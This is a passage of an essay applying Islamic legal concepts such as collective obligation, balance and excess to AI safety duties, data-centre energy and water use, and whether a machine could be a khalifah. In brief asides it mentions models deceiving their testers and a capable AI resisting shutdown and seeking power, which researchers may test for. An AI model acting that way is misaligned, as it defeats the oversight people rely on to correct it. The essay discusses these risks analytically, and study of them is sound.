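This reply is convincing, but it proves less than some people may want. The owner of a dam owns the concrete but not the lives of the people in the valley below, so he must keep the dam sound, let qualified people inspect it and warn the valley if it cracks. It does not follow that the villagers may elect his board. A baker also has some power over his customers, but they can buy bread elsewhere, while the villagers cannot avoid a flood. Duties of inspection and warning should therefore grow with the harm a company could do and with how little the people at risk can do to avoid it. Whether the public should also appoint or remove a company's leaders is a further political question that 4:58 does not settle.

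### When the powerful quote the doctrine

Rulers have also found the language of trust useful. Someone who holds power on trust from God can present criticism as disobedience to God and cite 4:59 in support. Even Ibn Taymiyya, who was severe with corrupt officials, repeated the saying that sixty years under an unjust ruler are better than one night without a ruler. His severity also achieved little. Bori doubts that his treatise had any effect on the reigning sultan, under whom bribery and the sale of posts flourished.

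Executives who call themselves stewards could similarly ask the public to trust them because they take their mission seriously. But Ibn Taymiyya treated authority as a trust, and for him this was a reason to examine an official's competence and honesty. Calling themselves stewards therefore does not exempt executives from examination, even if they are sincere.

God also limits obedience within 4:59 by requiring believers who disagree to refer the matter to Him and the Messenger, so those in authority do not have the last word. In one hadith, a commander lost his temper, had his men light a fire and ordered them to walk into it, reminding them that the Prophet had told them to obey him. They refused. When the Prophet heard about it, he said that if they had gone in they would never have come out, and that obedience is due only in what is right. An engineer could refuse on the same grounds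 if her manager ordered her to release a model that she had good reason to think nobody could control.

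## Collective obligation and the risks of AI

An engineer who refuses to release a dangerous model may have done her own duty, but her refusal does not make the model safer. Someone still has to find the fault, test the repair and perhaps draft a law that stops other companies from releasing something similar. In Islamic law, necessary work that is not assigned to any particular person is a *fard kifaya*, or collective obligation. The obligation lapses for everyone once enough people fulfil it, but if nobody does, everyone capable of fulfilling it is at fault. A *fard ayn*, by contrast, is an obligation that each person must fulfil individually.

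Funerals are the standard example of a collective obligation. When a Muslim dies, others must wash and shroud the body, pray over it and bury it. If some neighbours do this, the rest of the town is excused, but if nobody does, the whole town is at fault. The five daily prayers are an individual obligation (fard ayn), so one person's prayers don't fulfil another's duty. Medicine is a collective obligation, like the funeral. A town needs physicians, and if enough people train as physicians, the others are free to do other work.

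Zulfiqar (2020), in *Collective Duties (farḍ kifāya) in Islamic Law*, translates *farḍ kifāya* literally as "sufficiency obligation", because it requires only that enough people act. Wahb (2021), in *Fard Kifayah*, cites the medieval jurist Ibn Daqiq al-Id, who thought such a duty exists to secure a benefit or prevent a harm, rather than to test particular people as prayer does.

### Who must act, and how much is enough

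Most Sunni legal theorists held that a collective obligation falls on every mukallaf at first, and that the people who perform it release the rest. They reasoned that everyone is at fault if it goes undone. A minority held that it falls only on some people, since God requires only that some act. The two sides agree about a town that buries its dead, but according to Wahb, they differ over how God would hold people to account in a town that doesn't. The majority view seems more workable, because on the minority view every resident of the negligent town could say that he was not among those obligated.

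Some theorists held that if the local people fail in the duty, it passes to anyone, however far away, who knows of the need and can meet it. A person who did not know is also responsible if he could have found out by asking. A bedridden man who hears of an unburied body is therefore not at fault, but a healthy man who deliberately avoids hearing about it is. Each person answers for his own omission, so nobody bears another soul's burden under this rule.

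A person is released from a collective duty if they think it highly probable that others have performed it, so a woman who sees the funeral procession set off can go home. Jurists such as al-Qarafi (d. 1285) also distinguished duties that a single performance completes, like pulling a drowning person out of a river, from duties that recur, like teaching. Al-Mawardi, the Baghdad judge, held that openly sinful people also have a duty to seek religious knowledge, but that their studies do not release anyone else from it, because Muslims must reject their fatwas.

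If only one person can do the work, it becomes a fard ayn for that person. Scholars agree on this, but not on what happens once someone has started. Wahb asks whether a student may drop out of training for a profession the community needs. Scholars gave no general answer and preferred to consider how great the need was and how practical it was to meet it. Wahb adds that if the student must finish, the community may have a duty to help.

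### Al-Shafi'i, al-Ghazali and al-Juwayni

Al-Shafi'i (d. 820), the founder of the Shafi'i school, gave one of the earliest surviving accounts of collective duties. Zulfiqar thinks the idea was already in circulation, since al-Shafi'i did little more than state the rule and connect it to Quranic verses on fighting. In 9:122, God tells the believers not to go out to battle all at once, and says that some from each group should devote themselves to understanding the religion and teach the others. In 4:95, God promises good to those who fight and to those who stay behind, but a greater reward to those who fight.

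Al-Ghazali applied the idea much more widely. In *The Book of Knowledge*, he counted medicine and arithmetic as religious duties, which he expected to surprise readers. He reasoned that a community would be in serious difficulty without them. People need arithmetic to trade and to divide inheritances, for example. He added farming, weaving, politics, tailoring and even cupping, a treatment that uses suction cups to draw blood. If a town had no cupper, he warned, "extinction would overtake its people". One practitioner was enough to release everybody else from the duty. He considered research into the finer points of medicine meritorious but not obligatory.

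Few doctors today would expect a town to die out because it had no cupper. Al-Ghazali's principle still holds, but his mistake shows that people can be wrong about which skills their survival depends on.

He also criticised communities that had more jurists than they needed but no Muslim physicians, since law and medicine were both collective duties. Zulfiqar reports that jurists generally preferred people to take up a duty that nobody was performing rather than one that others had already fulfilled, even if more work on the fulfilled duty would still do some good.

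Al-Juwayni (d. 1085), al-Ghazali's teacher, went further and ranked collective duties above individual ones. He argued that neglecting an individual duty harms only the person who neglects it, whereas neglecting a collective duty harms all Muslims. Most legal theorists disagreed. Wahb thinks the dispute is closer to a question about private and public interests, though people often misdescribe it as a ranking of rituals. AbuTaleb and colleagues side with al-Juwayni, perhaps without meaning to, when they write that communal obligations generally outweigh individual ones if resources are limited. The choice of ranking would seldom matter to a Muslim engineer, since she can pray in a few minutes and go back to repairing the model.

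### Few writers apply it to AI

Few sources connect fard kifaya with AI, and most of them are not about danger. AbuTaleb and colleagues use the term once, when discussing how to choose between worthwhile AI projects. Their example is a school that can afford either personalised tutoring software or tools for preserving Arabic. Ranking communal duties above individual ones does little to help the school choose, because both projects would serve the community. In Sinar Daily's *AI technology complements fardhu kifayah*, an interview with the Malaysian AI engineer Fairoza Amira Hamzah, the duty is more about using AI, for instance to process pilgrims' visas. She also wants Muslims to enter the field to make it less biased.

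Two works come closer to addressing risk, though neither is about AI. Wahb suggests that fighting the Covid-19 pandemic had become a collective duty, because the disease threatened human life, which Islamic law aims to preserve. *Islamic Law, Collective Obligations and Pursuing a Just Global Order* proposes collective obligations as a way to manage global crises, including inequality and poverty.

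The same reasoning extends to AI if AI could kill large numbers of people. Whether it could is a factual question, and a reader who thinks the danger is imaginary has no collective duty to reduce it. But the rule about people who could have asked applies here too. Employees of the leading companies say their strongest models may be too unsafe to release, so a capable person can't just decline to look into the danger.

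### Research, testing, teaching and law

None of these writers works out who would have to do what about AI risk, but the classical rules offer some guidance. Technical safety research is most like medicine because it takes years of training and few people can do it, but everyone else could help pay for the training. Al-Ghazali's complaint about jurists would apply to a country where nearly all the best computer scientists made models more powerful and hardly any studied how to control them. He also distinguished necessary knowledge from refinements. Finding out whether a model deceives its testers is closer to necessary knowledge, while making it refuse requests more politely is closer to a refinement.

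Companies may want AI systems to do much of this research. The eleventh-century jurist al-Shirazi considered a similar question, whether humans are released from a collective duty if angels or jinn perform it. He had some reason to take this seriously, because angels are said to have washed the body of Hanzala, a Companion of the Prophet who died in battle. If the purpose of a collective duty is to prevent a harm, as Ibn Daqiq al-Id held, it should not matter much who prevents it, so safety research by an AI system could count towards fulfilling the duty. People would still need good grounds for thinking it highly probable that the research had worked, and asking the same system would not be enough.

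While a company keeps a model to itself, only its own staff can test it, so testing becomes their individual duty, as a collective duty does for anyone who alone can fulfil it. Yet outsiders have reason to discount a company's report on its own product, even if the staff are honest. Testing that others cannot rely on does not fulfil the duty, just as the studies of al-Mawardi's sinful scholars do not fulfil theirs. The company should therefore let qualified outsiders test the model. This also makes the duty collective again, because more people can then fulfil it.

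Muslim institutions have done the most in public education. In October 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2025) announced a joint project with AI and Faith to help pastors, imams and religious teachers guide their communities on AI. AI and Faith and IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* offers a Muslim curriculum and a Christian one. The Muslim version has a five-unit participant handbook, a facilitator guide and slides. Its pilot sites included Lighthouse Mosque in Oakland, the IMAN Center in Kirkland, Washington, and Zaytuna College in Berkeley. IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI Partners* lists Ali-Reza Bhojani, who teaches Islamic ethics at the University of Birmingham, as one of the project's partners.

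Groups spend an hour and a half to two hours on each unit, and in the last one they decide how to apply what they have learned. The final step is to take part in discussion at home, in the community and on public policy. AI and Faith and IST publicly justify the project by saying that AI's development does not adequately represent the people it affects. Their argument is about who gets a say, whereas fard kifaya is about who has to do the work, but the course would serve either purpose. Ten hours of study may equip a congregation to ask a legislator who examines a model, though not to examine one themselves. Participants should know that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, funds the project, although the organisers expect them to reach different conclusions.

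A second programme was hiring in January 2026, when IslamiCity (2026) advertised for someone to design and teach an online course, based on Islamic legal theory, about advanced AI. Two programmes are a start, but they cannot make it highly probable that Muslims in general understand the risks.

Regulation is different because ordinary people cannot perform it. Jurists gave the ruler a large part in collective duties. In war, he decided how many fighters were enough and when the duty ended. He also had to help support abandoned children who needed money. *Turning the Collective Obligation into an Individual Obligation*, an article in an Iranian journal, argues that in complex societies such duties fall on society as a legal person, and its chief manager must ensure that citizens perform them. This argument fits the regulation of AI companies, which only a state can compel, but it might encourage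 citizens to leave everything to the state. Wahb gives a counterexample from the fifteenth century, when the jurist Ibn al-Humam told Muslims in places such as Valencia, where non-Muslims had taken power, to appoint a judge as best they could. Similarly, people whose government ignores AI could fund independent testers and press for a law. AbuTaleb and colleagues want Muslim scholars, technologists and lawyers to form a consortium that would set standards, audit systems and lobby.

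### The volunteer's dilemma

When everyone is responsible, each person may wait for somebody else to act. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem mathematically in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. The jurists had no such model, and neither Wahb nor Zulfiqar draws the comparison, but it helps show what shared blame can achieve.

Suppose *N* people face a danger that any one of them can remove. Whoever acts pays a cost *c*, and everyone gains a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*. They must all decide at once, without knowing what the others will do. Suppose also that each has the same chance *q* of doing nothing, and that nobody could do better by changing that chance. Acting and waiting must then be equally attractive. A person who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. One who waits gets *b* unless all the others wait too, which is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)) on average. Setting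 these equal gives *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*, so the chance that nobody acts is

*q*^*N* = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

The table assumes that the burden of acting is a tenth of the benefit each person stands to gain. In the last column, if nobody acts, each person also suffers blame as bad as losing the benefit, which doubles the stake.

| People | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that nobody acts, with blame |
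|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

A group of ten is nearly eight times as likely as a group of two to let the danger go unchecked. If each of the ten bears the full blame, that chance falls from about 8% to about 4%, but if they share one portion of blame between them, it falls only to about 7%. The jurists' formula assigns blame in the more effective way, since it makes everyone sinful without dividing the sin among the townspeople.

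Even so, a hundred people who fear blame do worse than two who don't. Other parts of the doctrine would probably help more. In the model, nobody can see what the others are doing, whereas a Muslim has to find out whether the work has been done unless there is good reason to think it has. A community can also appoint someone. The model predicts that one person named to do the work will always do it if she gains more than she loses by acting. For AI, this suggests assigning each important test to a particular team instead of telling the whole field that safety is everybody's responsibility.

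The percentages do not predict anything about AI. One volunteer can pull a child out of a river, but controlling advanced AI may take thousands of people with different skills. The prospect of blame before God also has no effect on people who don't expect it, and many people who build AI presumably don't.

### When is there enough safety work?

Each new AI model may bring dangers that the last one did not, so safety work is more like teaching, which every generation needs again, than burial, which is done once. A high probability that others have fulfilled the duty is also too lenient a standard when the danger is very large. A man on a riverbank who is 90% sure that someone has already pulled out a drowning child should still look. Wahb reports a single standard for all collective duties, but it would be reasonable to demand more confidence when millions of lives are at stake.

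The opposite mistake would be to say that no amount of safety work is ever enough. Then every capable person would always be at fault, including a computer scientist who uses her skills to look for cancer drugs. It would be better to define what counts as enough for particular tasks, for example that two independent teams must examine every new frontier model before anyone outside the company can use it. Once enough people were doing that, she would no longer be at fault for working on cancer drugs instead, at least as far as that task is concerned.

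### Whose duty is it?

Jurists never explicitly defined the "community" that bears a collective duty. Zulfiqar thinks this may have been deliberate, because they were using the duties themselves to work out who belonged to a moral community. Wahb writes mainly for Muslims in North America, and the duty to provide a Muslim funeral naturally falls on Muslims. But a dangerous AI system would threaten everyone, and most of the people able to make it safe are not Muslims.

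If a secular laboratory in London removed the harm, Muslims in Jakarta would have nothing left to do about it. Until then, they would have the most reason to take up work they can do and others neglect, such as testing models in Malay and Urdu, since AbuTaleb and colleagues report that developers train their models mostly on English. Non-Muslims have no reason to accept that they sin against a rule of Islamic law, but many would agree that if people could have prevented a disaster and all stood by, they are all to blame.

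### If rivals must act together

Some safety measures work only if several companies take them. One swimmer can save a drowning child, but one company that stops training powerful models does not remove the danger if three rivals continue. In such cases, "enough people" may mean all the leading developers, and each has an excuse to wait until the others agree.

Agreeing to slow AI development carries legal risks. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could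 discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

The allegation may well fail, because several executives can say that slowing down would be wise without having agreed to do it. The concern behind competition law is still serious, because companies that agree to hold back their products could be protecting their profits and calling it safety. Fard kifaya does not exempt them from the law. Jurists let a town under imminent attack defend itself without waiting for the ruler's permission, and an executive might claim that AI is a similar emergency. But companies that decided for themselves when an emergency suspended competition law would be judging their own case. Wahb also says that the arrangements Muslim minorities make for themselves must not conflict with the law of the land.

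The ruler's traditional role offers a better solution. A government could permit safety talks under supervision, or order every leading company to pause at the same time, which would remove the need for a private agreement. Companies that cannot lawfully make such an agreement are not at fault for failing to make one, since the duty falls only on those who can perform it. They can still ask for permission, as Amodei did, and share safety research where the law allows. Each could also stop training its own models without any agreement.

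## Balance, waste and the resources that AI consumes

Training a powerful AI model takes a great deal of electricity and water, even if the model never harms anyone. Muslim writers concerned about this appeal mainly to two Quranic ideas, *mizan* (the balance God set in creation) and *israf* (excess). They usually cite the verses in a line or two, without explaining what the verses require, and then move on to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI.

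### A balance in the sky and in the market

In Quran 55:5–9, the sun and moon follow a fixed reckoning, trees bow down, and God raises the sky and sets up the balance (*mizan*). God then tells people not to transgress in the balance, but to weigh fairly and not give short measure. *Mizan* is also the everyday word for a pair of scales. The early commentator Mujahid took the balance in 55:7 to mean justice, and Ibn Kathir agreed, while other exegetes thought it meant actual scales. Environmental writers usually take it to mean the order of nature, as does the title of the 2024 covenant *Al-Mizan*.

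The context supports the environmental reading, because the balance is mentioned straight after the sun, the moon and the trees. But the command in 55:9 is about weighing goods, and in 83:1–3 God condemns traders who demand full measure from others and give less themselves. The two readings lead to different complaints about a data centre. If it pumps so much groundwater that a nearby marsh dries out, its owner upsets the order of nature. If local households have to pay for power lines that only the data centre needs, the owner has given them short measure, even if the marsh is unharmed.

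### Excess and squandering

In 7:31, God tells people to eat and drink but not to go to excess (israf). Food and drink are lawful, so israf here means too much of something lawful. In 6:141, he tells farmers to eat from their harvest and give away what they owe on it, again without excess. Some early commentators connected this verse with Thabit ibn Qays, a Companion who gave away the fruit of his date palms until he had none left for his family. If they were right, israf can also include giving too much away.

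Squandering, or *tabdhir*, is a different fault. God calls squanderers the brothers of devils (17:26–27). Mujahid said that a man who spent his whole fortune on what is right would not be a squanderer, but one who spent a handful of grain on what is wrong would be. Al-Jurjani (d. 1413), in his dictionary of technical terms, defined israf as spending more than one should on something proper and tabdhir as spending on something improper. Not everyone distinguishes the two words, and the Quran also uses israf for sin in general (39:53).

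Al-Jurjani's distinction gives two tests for any use of resources. The first is whether the use serves a worthy purpose, and the second is whether it takes more than that purpose needs. A caterer who cooks for two hundred guests when a hundred have booked fails the second test. If he cooks one meal just to film himself throwing it at a wall, he probably fails the first, although he wastes much less food.

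### Washing at a flowing river

A hadith in Ibn Majah's collection applies the idea of excess to the use of water. The Prophet passed a Companion called Sa'd, who was washing for prayer, and asked him what this excess was. Sa'd asked whether there could be excess in washing for prayer. The Prophet said there could, even at a flowing river.

Scholars dispute whether the report is authentic. Al-Busiri, a fifteenth-century hadith critic, judged it weak because of two men in its chain of transmission. The twentieth-century scholar al-Albani at first considered it weak too, but later graded it good. The practice it recommends has firmer support, since al-Bukhari and Muslim both record that the Prophet washed for prayer with one *mudd* of water, roughly two-thirds of a litre. Al-Nawawi (d. 1277), a Shafi'i jurist, reported that scholars agreed in disapproving of wasting water, even on the seashore,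 though he thought such waste was more likely discouraged than forbidden.

Sa'd's excess is a fault even though most of the water he uses runs back into the river and nobody downstream goes without. By the same reasoning, a company whose solar farm produces more power than it can sell may not use the surplus for pointless computing. Abundance does not make a purpose worthy or increase the amount it needs, but it does affect how serious the fault is. Al-Nawawi's mild verdict was about water that nobody lacked. A company that drains a town's wells during a drought harms other people, which jurists treat much more severely.

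### What writers on AI recommend

AbuTaleb and colleagues give the most practical advice, although they base it on stewardship and mention neither mizan nor israf in their passage on the environment. They think Muslims cannot realistically avoid AI. They say Islamic ethics permits, and sometimes requires, using less AI or none where the ecological harm outweighs the benefits to the community. They want Muslim professionals to push for smaller and more efficient models, for companies to be open about how much computing and data they use, and for benchmarks of responsible resource use. They do not explain how to tell when the harm outweighs the benefits, and their call for benchmarks suggests they know that such a benchmark is missing.

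Rabiu, Sabo and colleagues apply mizan and israf to data centres in *From Khilāfah to Cloud Computing*. They count excessive energy use, redundant computation and inefficient data storage as israf. They would ask of any AI system whether it protects life, preserves intellectual integrity, avoids wasting wealth and resources, and safeguards future generations. They promise a rubric for evaluating AI systems and data centres in their abstract, but they attach no scores or limits to these questions. They also report interviewing 25 experts, but they quote none of them and later describe their data as published literature, so the interviews add little support.

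They seem undecided about growth. They want balanced growth instead of "uncontrolled expansion", but they also describe their goal as "not technological limitation but sustainable optimization", and a company could optimise every building it owns while still adding ten more.

Zulfikar (2026), in *Islamic Ecotheology on the Carbon Footprint of Artificial Intelligence*, uses stronger language, calling the AI industry's exploitation of energy and natural resources a new form of *fasad*, the corruption on earth that God forbids in 7:56 and blames on human actions in 30:41. His recommendations are milder. He asks for energy efficiency, lower emissions and a fair distribution of AI's benefits and burdens. He gives no threshold either, and the verses do not identify which uses of electricity are corrupt, so he would need something like the two tests to distinguish a hospital's AI system from a spammer's.

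Both articles also rely on old figures. They repeat a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that developing one language model could emit as much carbon as several cars do over their lifetimes. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, where the model was developed, calculated that the actual emissions were 88 times smaller. Zulfikar lists their paper in his bibliography but does not mention the correction. He also cites a 2024 projection that data centres would use more than 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2026, which now looks far too high.

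### How much electricity and water?

The projection came from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose estimates most writers on the subject use. It estimated that data centres consumed about 415 TWh in 2024. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives a figure of 485 TWh for 2025, a rise of 17%, and projects 950 TWh for 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported a newer projection in November of roughly 1,000 TWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies. Estimates of recent consumption also differ. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) covers a report with a lower 2025 figure of 447 TWh, rising to 565 TWh in 2026.

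World electricity consumption was 28,200 TWh in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so data centres used about 1.7% of it. Their share is much larger in some places. The IEA expects them to account for almost half of the growth in American electricity demand up to 2030, and as much as a fifth of the growth in Malaysia.

Data centres use much of this electricity for work unrelated to AI, such as storing photographs, processing payments and streaming films. Consumption by AI-focused centres grew by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030. The agency expects consumption by all data centres to double over the same period, so the AI-focused centres' share would grow by about half.

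Estimates of water use are rougher. In 2025 the IEA estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres a year, including the water used to generate their electricity, and could consume 1,200 billion litres a year by 2030. Pengfei Li and colleagues estimated in 2023 that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could have evaporated 700,000 litres of fresh water in the data centres themselves. Unlike the water that Sa'd used, evaporated water does not run back into the same river.

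### A billion prompts a day

A person who uses a chatbot may wonder whether each question is wasteful. AbuTaleb and colleagues cite a figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a standard text prompt, which they compare to watching television for less than nine seconds. Google published the same figure in 2025 for the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot, and reported that such a prompt also uses 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. The energy figure does not include training the model.

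Suppose people send a billion such prompts every day. That takes 240 megawatt-hours a day (1,000,000,000 × 0.24 watt-hours), or about 0.088 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. This is roughly 0.02% of the 415 TWh that data centres consumed in 2024, and a slightly smaller share of the 2025 total. The IEA similarly estimates that if simple AI prompts replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centres' consumption.

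| Use | Electricity |
|---|---|
| Ten text prompts a day for a year | 0.9 kWh |
| Training GPT-3 (Patterson and colleagues' estimate) | 1.3 GWh |
| A billion text prompts a day for a year | 88 GWh |
| One 100-megawatt data centre at full power for a year | 876 GWh |
| All data centres in 2025 | 485,000 GWh |

Someone who gives up ten prompts a day saves about as much electricity in a year as a two-kilowatt heater uses in half an hour. An engineer who cuts the electricity use of one 100-megawatt data centre by a tenth saves as much as the whole world would by giving up the billion prompts. Giving up prompts saves little water too. One frugal ablution with a mudd of water uses about as much as 2,500 prompts, although Google's figure omits the water used at power stations.

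These figures cover only simple text requests. According to the IEA, video generation, long reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. If each of the billion requests took a thousand times as much, they would use 88 TWh a year, or 18% of what data centres consumed in 2025. A user who wants to avoid waste should therefore worry more about requesting a video when a paragraph would do than about how many questions she asks.

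The small amount of resources each prompt uses does not excuse a Muslim from thrift altogether. The Prophet corrected Sa'd at a river, where using less water saved practically nothing, so the amount saved cannot be the only reason to avoid excess. A Muslim may therefore have a religious reason not to generate forty pictures to keep one. But an imam worried about the climate would be mistaken to preach only about prompts, since decisions about what to train and what to build matter most.

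### Training and construction

Few people make those decisions. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, driven by data centres, and planned to spend 75% more in 2026. If accountability grows with ability, as Llewellyn and Khalid hold, the companies' executives are accountable for much more than their users.

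The test of purpose is hard to apply to training, because developers build general models before they know everything people will do with them. AbuTaleb and colleagues offer the rule that definite harms take precedence over speculative benefits. The electricity use is certain and the benefits of an untrained model are speculative, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid almost all research. It is more reasonable to ask developers to do a small trial run first and stop if the results are poor. A company that trains a model nearly identical to its rival's, mainly to advertise one of its own, has a weaker case than one trying to detect a disease that doctors miss.

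The test of proportion is easier to apply to construction. Many American data-centre developers plan to generate their own power from gas rather than wait for a grid connection. The IEA calculates that a reliable supply requires generating capacity 30% to 70% above the data centre's demand. The extra turbines are not waste if the site needs them, just as a hospital needs its spare generator. But a grid connection would make most of them unnecessary, so developers are building them largely to save time. Whether that is excessive depends on why they are in a hurry. Getting a flood-warning system running before the rainy season is a much better reason than launching a product before a competitor does.

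Mizan in its market sense bears on who pays for the electricity grid that data centres use. The IEA finds that data centres do not necessarily raise electricity prices, and can lower them in places with spare power by sharing the grid's fixed costs. Where supplies are tight, data centres may force utilities to build new lines and power stations. Governments decide how to divide the cost of building these, and Qur'an 55:9 gives a Muslim official a reason to charge data centres for the costs they cause.

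### Does efficiency help?

Efficient technology can increase total consumption. The English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after better steam engines made steam power cheaper. Rabiu and colleagues mention this "rebound effect", and recent figures fit it. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, according to the IEA, yet data centres' total consumption keeps rising. This does not prove that efficiency caused the rise, since AI companies also attracted three times as many users in a year and the models gained new capabilities. Still, smaller and more efficient models alone may not reduce consumption if people respond by running many more of them.

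The two tests provide part of an answer because they apply to total use as well as to each use. A man who halves the water he uses for each washing but washes ten times before each prayer is still wasting water. But an increase in total use isn't always excessive. If cheaper AI lets a clinic read scans for twice as many patients, the clinic may use more electricity overall for a worthwhile purpose. Rebound is a problem when the additional uses are trivial, or when even worthy uses add up to more than the local river or grid can support.

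### Can AI pay for itself?

Defenders of AI can reply that it will save more energy than it consumes. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as adjusting industrial processes, could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is roughly 3,600 TWh, almost four times what the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030.

The estimate assumes that companies overcome the obstacles to using AI in this way, but Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the energy sector is struggling to adopt tools that would improve efficiency. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. The agency also estimates that if AI speeds up economic growth, it could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which might cancel the saving.

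Even if AI delivers these savings, they justify only the uses that produce them, not everything else that runs on the same computers. A cement works that cuts its fuel bill with AI has good reason to use the electricity its model needs. Its savings don't justify the electricity used by an app that floods the internet with unwatched videos.

### Principles without a number

None of these writers says how many terawatt-hours are too many, and critics may think a rule against excess is useless without a limit. Jurists set numbers for some duties, such as the 2.5% of their savings that Muslims with enough wealth owe each year in alms, but not for israf (excess). Even the mudd of water is an example to follow, and anyone who needs more to wash properly may use it.

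The command in 55:9 to weigh fairly has the same gap, since it does not define the units of weight. People settled on standard weights, and market inspectors checked them. A water authority could likewise decide how many litres data centres may take from a dry valley, and lower the limit in a drought. It would need honest figures from the companies, which is one reason to take AbuTaleb and colleagues' demand for openness seriously. The IEA also wants companies to disclose their energy use more systematically.

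Some disagreements would remain even with perfect figures. Two people who accept the tests could reach opposite conclusions about the projected tripling of AI-focused data centres' consumption, because one expects the new models to cure diseases and the other expects them to be used mostly for advertising. They could still agree that a company should not cool its computers with a village's drinking water when it could afford a system that uses much less.

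## Could an artificial being be a khalifah?

Most Muslim writers on AI take for granted that a company can answer for draining a village's wells to cool its computers, but that the computers cannot. If a machine could one day answer for its own acts, people would no longer be the only ones to blame for them, and humanity might not be the only possible khalifah.

Whether a machine could be a khalifah involves four questions, which may have different answers. Could it have conscious experiences? Could it be a mukallaf, whom God holds accountable? Could it share the trust that human beings carry in 33:72? Could it replace humanity as successor on earth? A cat is presumably conscious but is not a mukallaf. The jinn are mukallafs, although 33:72 does not mention them. If people died out, rats might take over the cities without anyone entrusting them with anything.

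### What a robot lacks

Ramy Abdin makes a detailed case against robots as khalifahs in a chapter of Brand, Kutz and Winter's *Instrumente Gottes* (2025), a German collection on religious robots. In Quran 15:29, God shapes the first human being from clay and breathes his spirit into him. Abdin takes this breath as the basis of human nature, which has three parts: the self (*nafs*), the spirit (*ruh*) and the heart (*qalb*). The self pulls a person towards food, sex and worldly success. Satan exploited it by offering Adam everlasting life and a kingdom that never decays (20:120). Someone who gives in can feel guilt, repent and gradually calm the self. In Abdin's view, a robot has no self to overcome, so it can easily do what a person finds difficult.

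Abdin also draws on the Moroccan philosopher Taha Abd al-Rahman, who describes reason as an activity that takes several forms. Abdin considers analysis, moral judgement and spiritual insight, and calls an intelligent machine an enormous extension of analysis. He accepts that robots have some potential for moral reasoning but doubts that they could have the conscience and compassion that hard cases require. He rules out spiritual insight for robots. He thinks it unreasonable to assign religious responsibility to a robot, because algorithms do not correspond to human understanding.

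Other writers stress that machines have no intention. An opponent of machine accountability could add that God has not addressed commands to them, and that nothing in the Quran suggests he will judge them after death.

### Which objections would a better machine remove?

The breath of God is a scriptural ground, but only for Adam. The Quran does not say that a creature without this breath cannot be accountable. It says God made the jinn from fire (15:27) and never mentions him breathing into them, yet he judges them.

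Most early theologians also rejected the division between body and soul until about the end of the eleventh century, as Mariam al-Attar explains in Canopy Forum's *What distinguishes humans from AI robots?* (2026). The Mu'tazili theologian Abd al-Jabbar thought life and power belonged to the whole body. To him, a soul that had them separately from the body made no more sense than blackness without a black object. He regarded the spirit as breath, which a body needs to live, just as it needs blood.

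The struggle of the self is mostly a metaphysical ground. It may explain why obedience earns credit, but it is less clear that accountability requires struggle. A woman who returns a lost purse without temptation has still done her duty, and she would have done wrong by keeping it. To be accountable, she needs only the ability to do otherwise.

Some AI safety researchers fear that a very capable system might resist being shut down and try to gather power, which is close to what Satan tempted Adam with. The system could do both without feeling any desire, so the resemblance doesn't show that it has a self. But researchers can at least test whether it behaves as if it had such desires.

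The lack of intention is a permanent obstacle if nothing that runs on algorithms can intend anything, but if present models only imitate intention, a later one might have it. Abd al-Jabbar defines a mukallaf as a being that is living, able, knowing and willing. His definition mentions no species and, as al-Attar puts it, applies "regardless of his/her ultimate ontological structure". Al-Attar nevertheless denies moral agency to humanlike robots "no matter how useful or advanced they become", which is more than the definition supports.

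The strongest obstacle in Abd al-Jabbar's definition is the word "living", because he thought life required breath, blood and a particular bodily structure. A program that runs on whichever computers are available does not have a single body. Al-Attar argues that persons have relationships and are vulnerable, with needs they must meet to survive. These reasons explain why people have rights that today's robots lack, but they do not rule out that an artificial being could someday be accountable.

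The absence of a divine command is harder to overcome. God says that he created jinn and humans to worship him (51:56), and he mentions no one else. If taklif means being under God's commands, a machine cannot acquire it just by becoming more intelligent. God also inspires the bee (16:68), but no one concludes that bees are mukallafs, so being addressed by God may be necessary for taklif but is not enough.

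The Quran's silence about judging machines is weaker evidence, because God could presumably raise and judge anything. He gathers the animals in 6:38, and in a hadith in Muslim's collection even a hornless sheep gets justice from a horned one. Identity is a harder problem, though, because if a developer makes a thousand copies of a model that has lied and then deletes the original, it is unclear which of them would answer for the lie. A machine might also appear on the Day of Judgment only as a witness, like the skins that testify against their owners in 41:21.

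### The jinn

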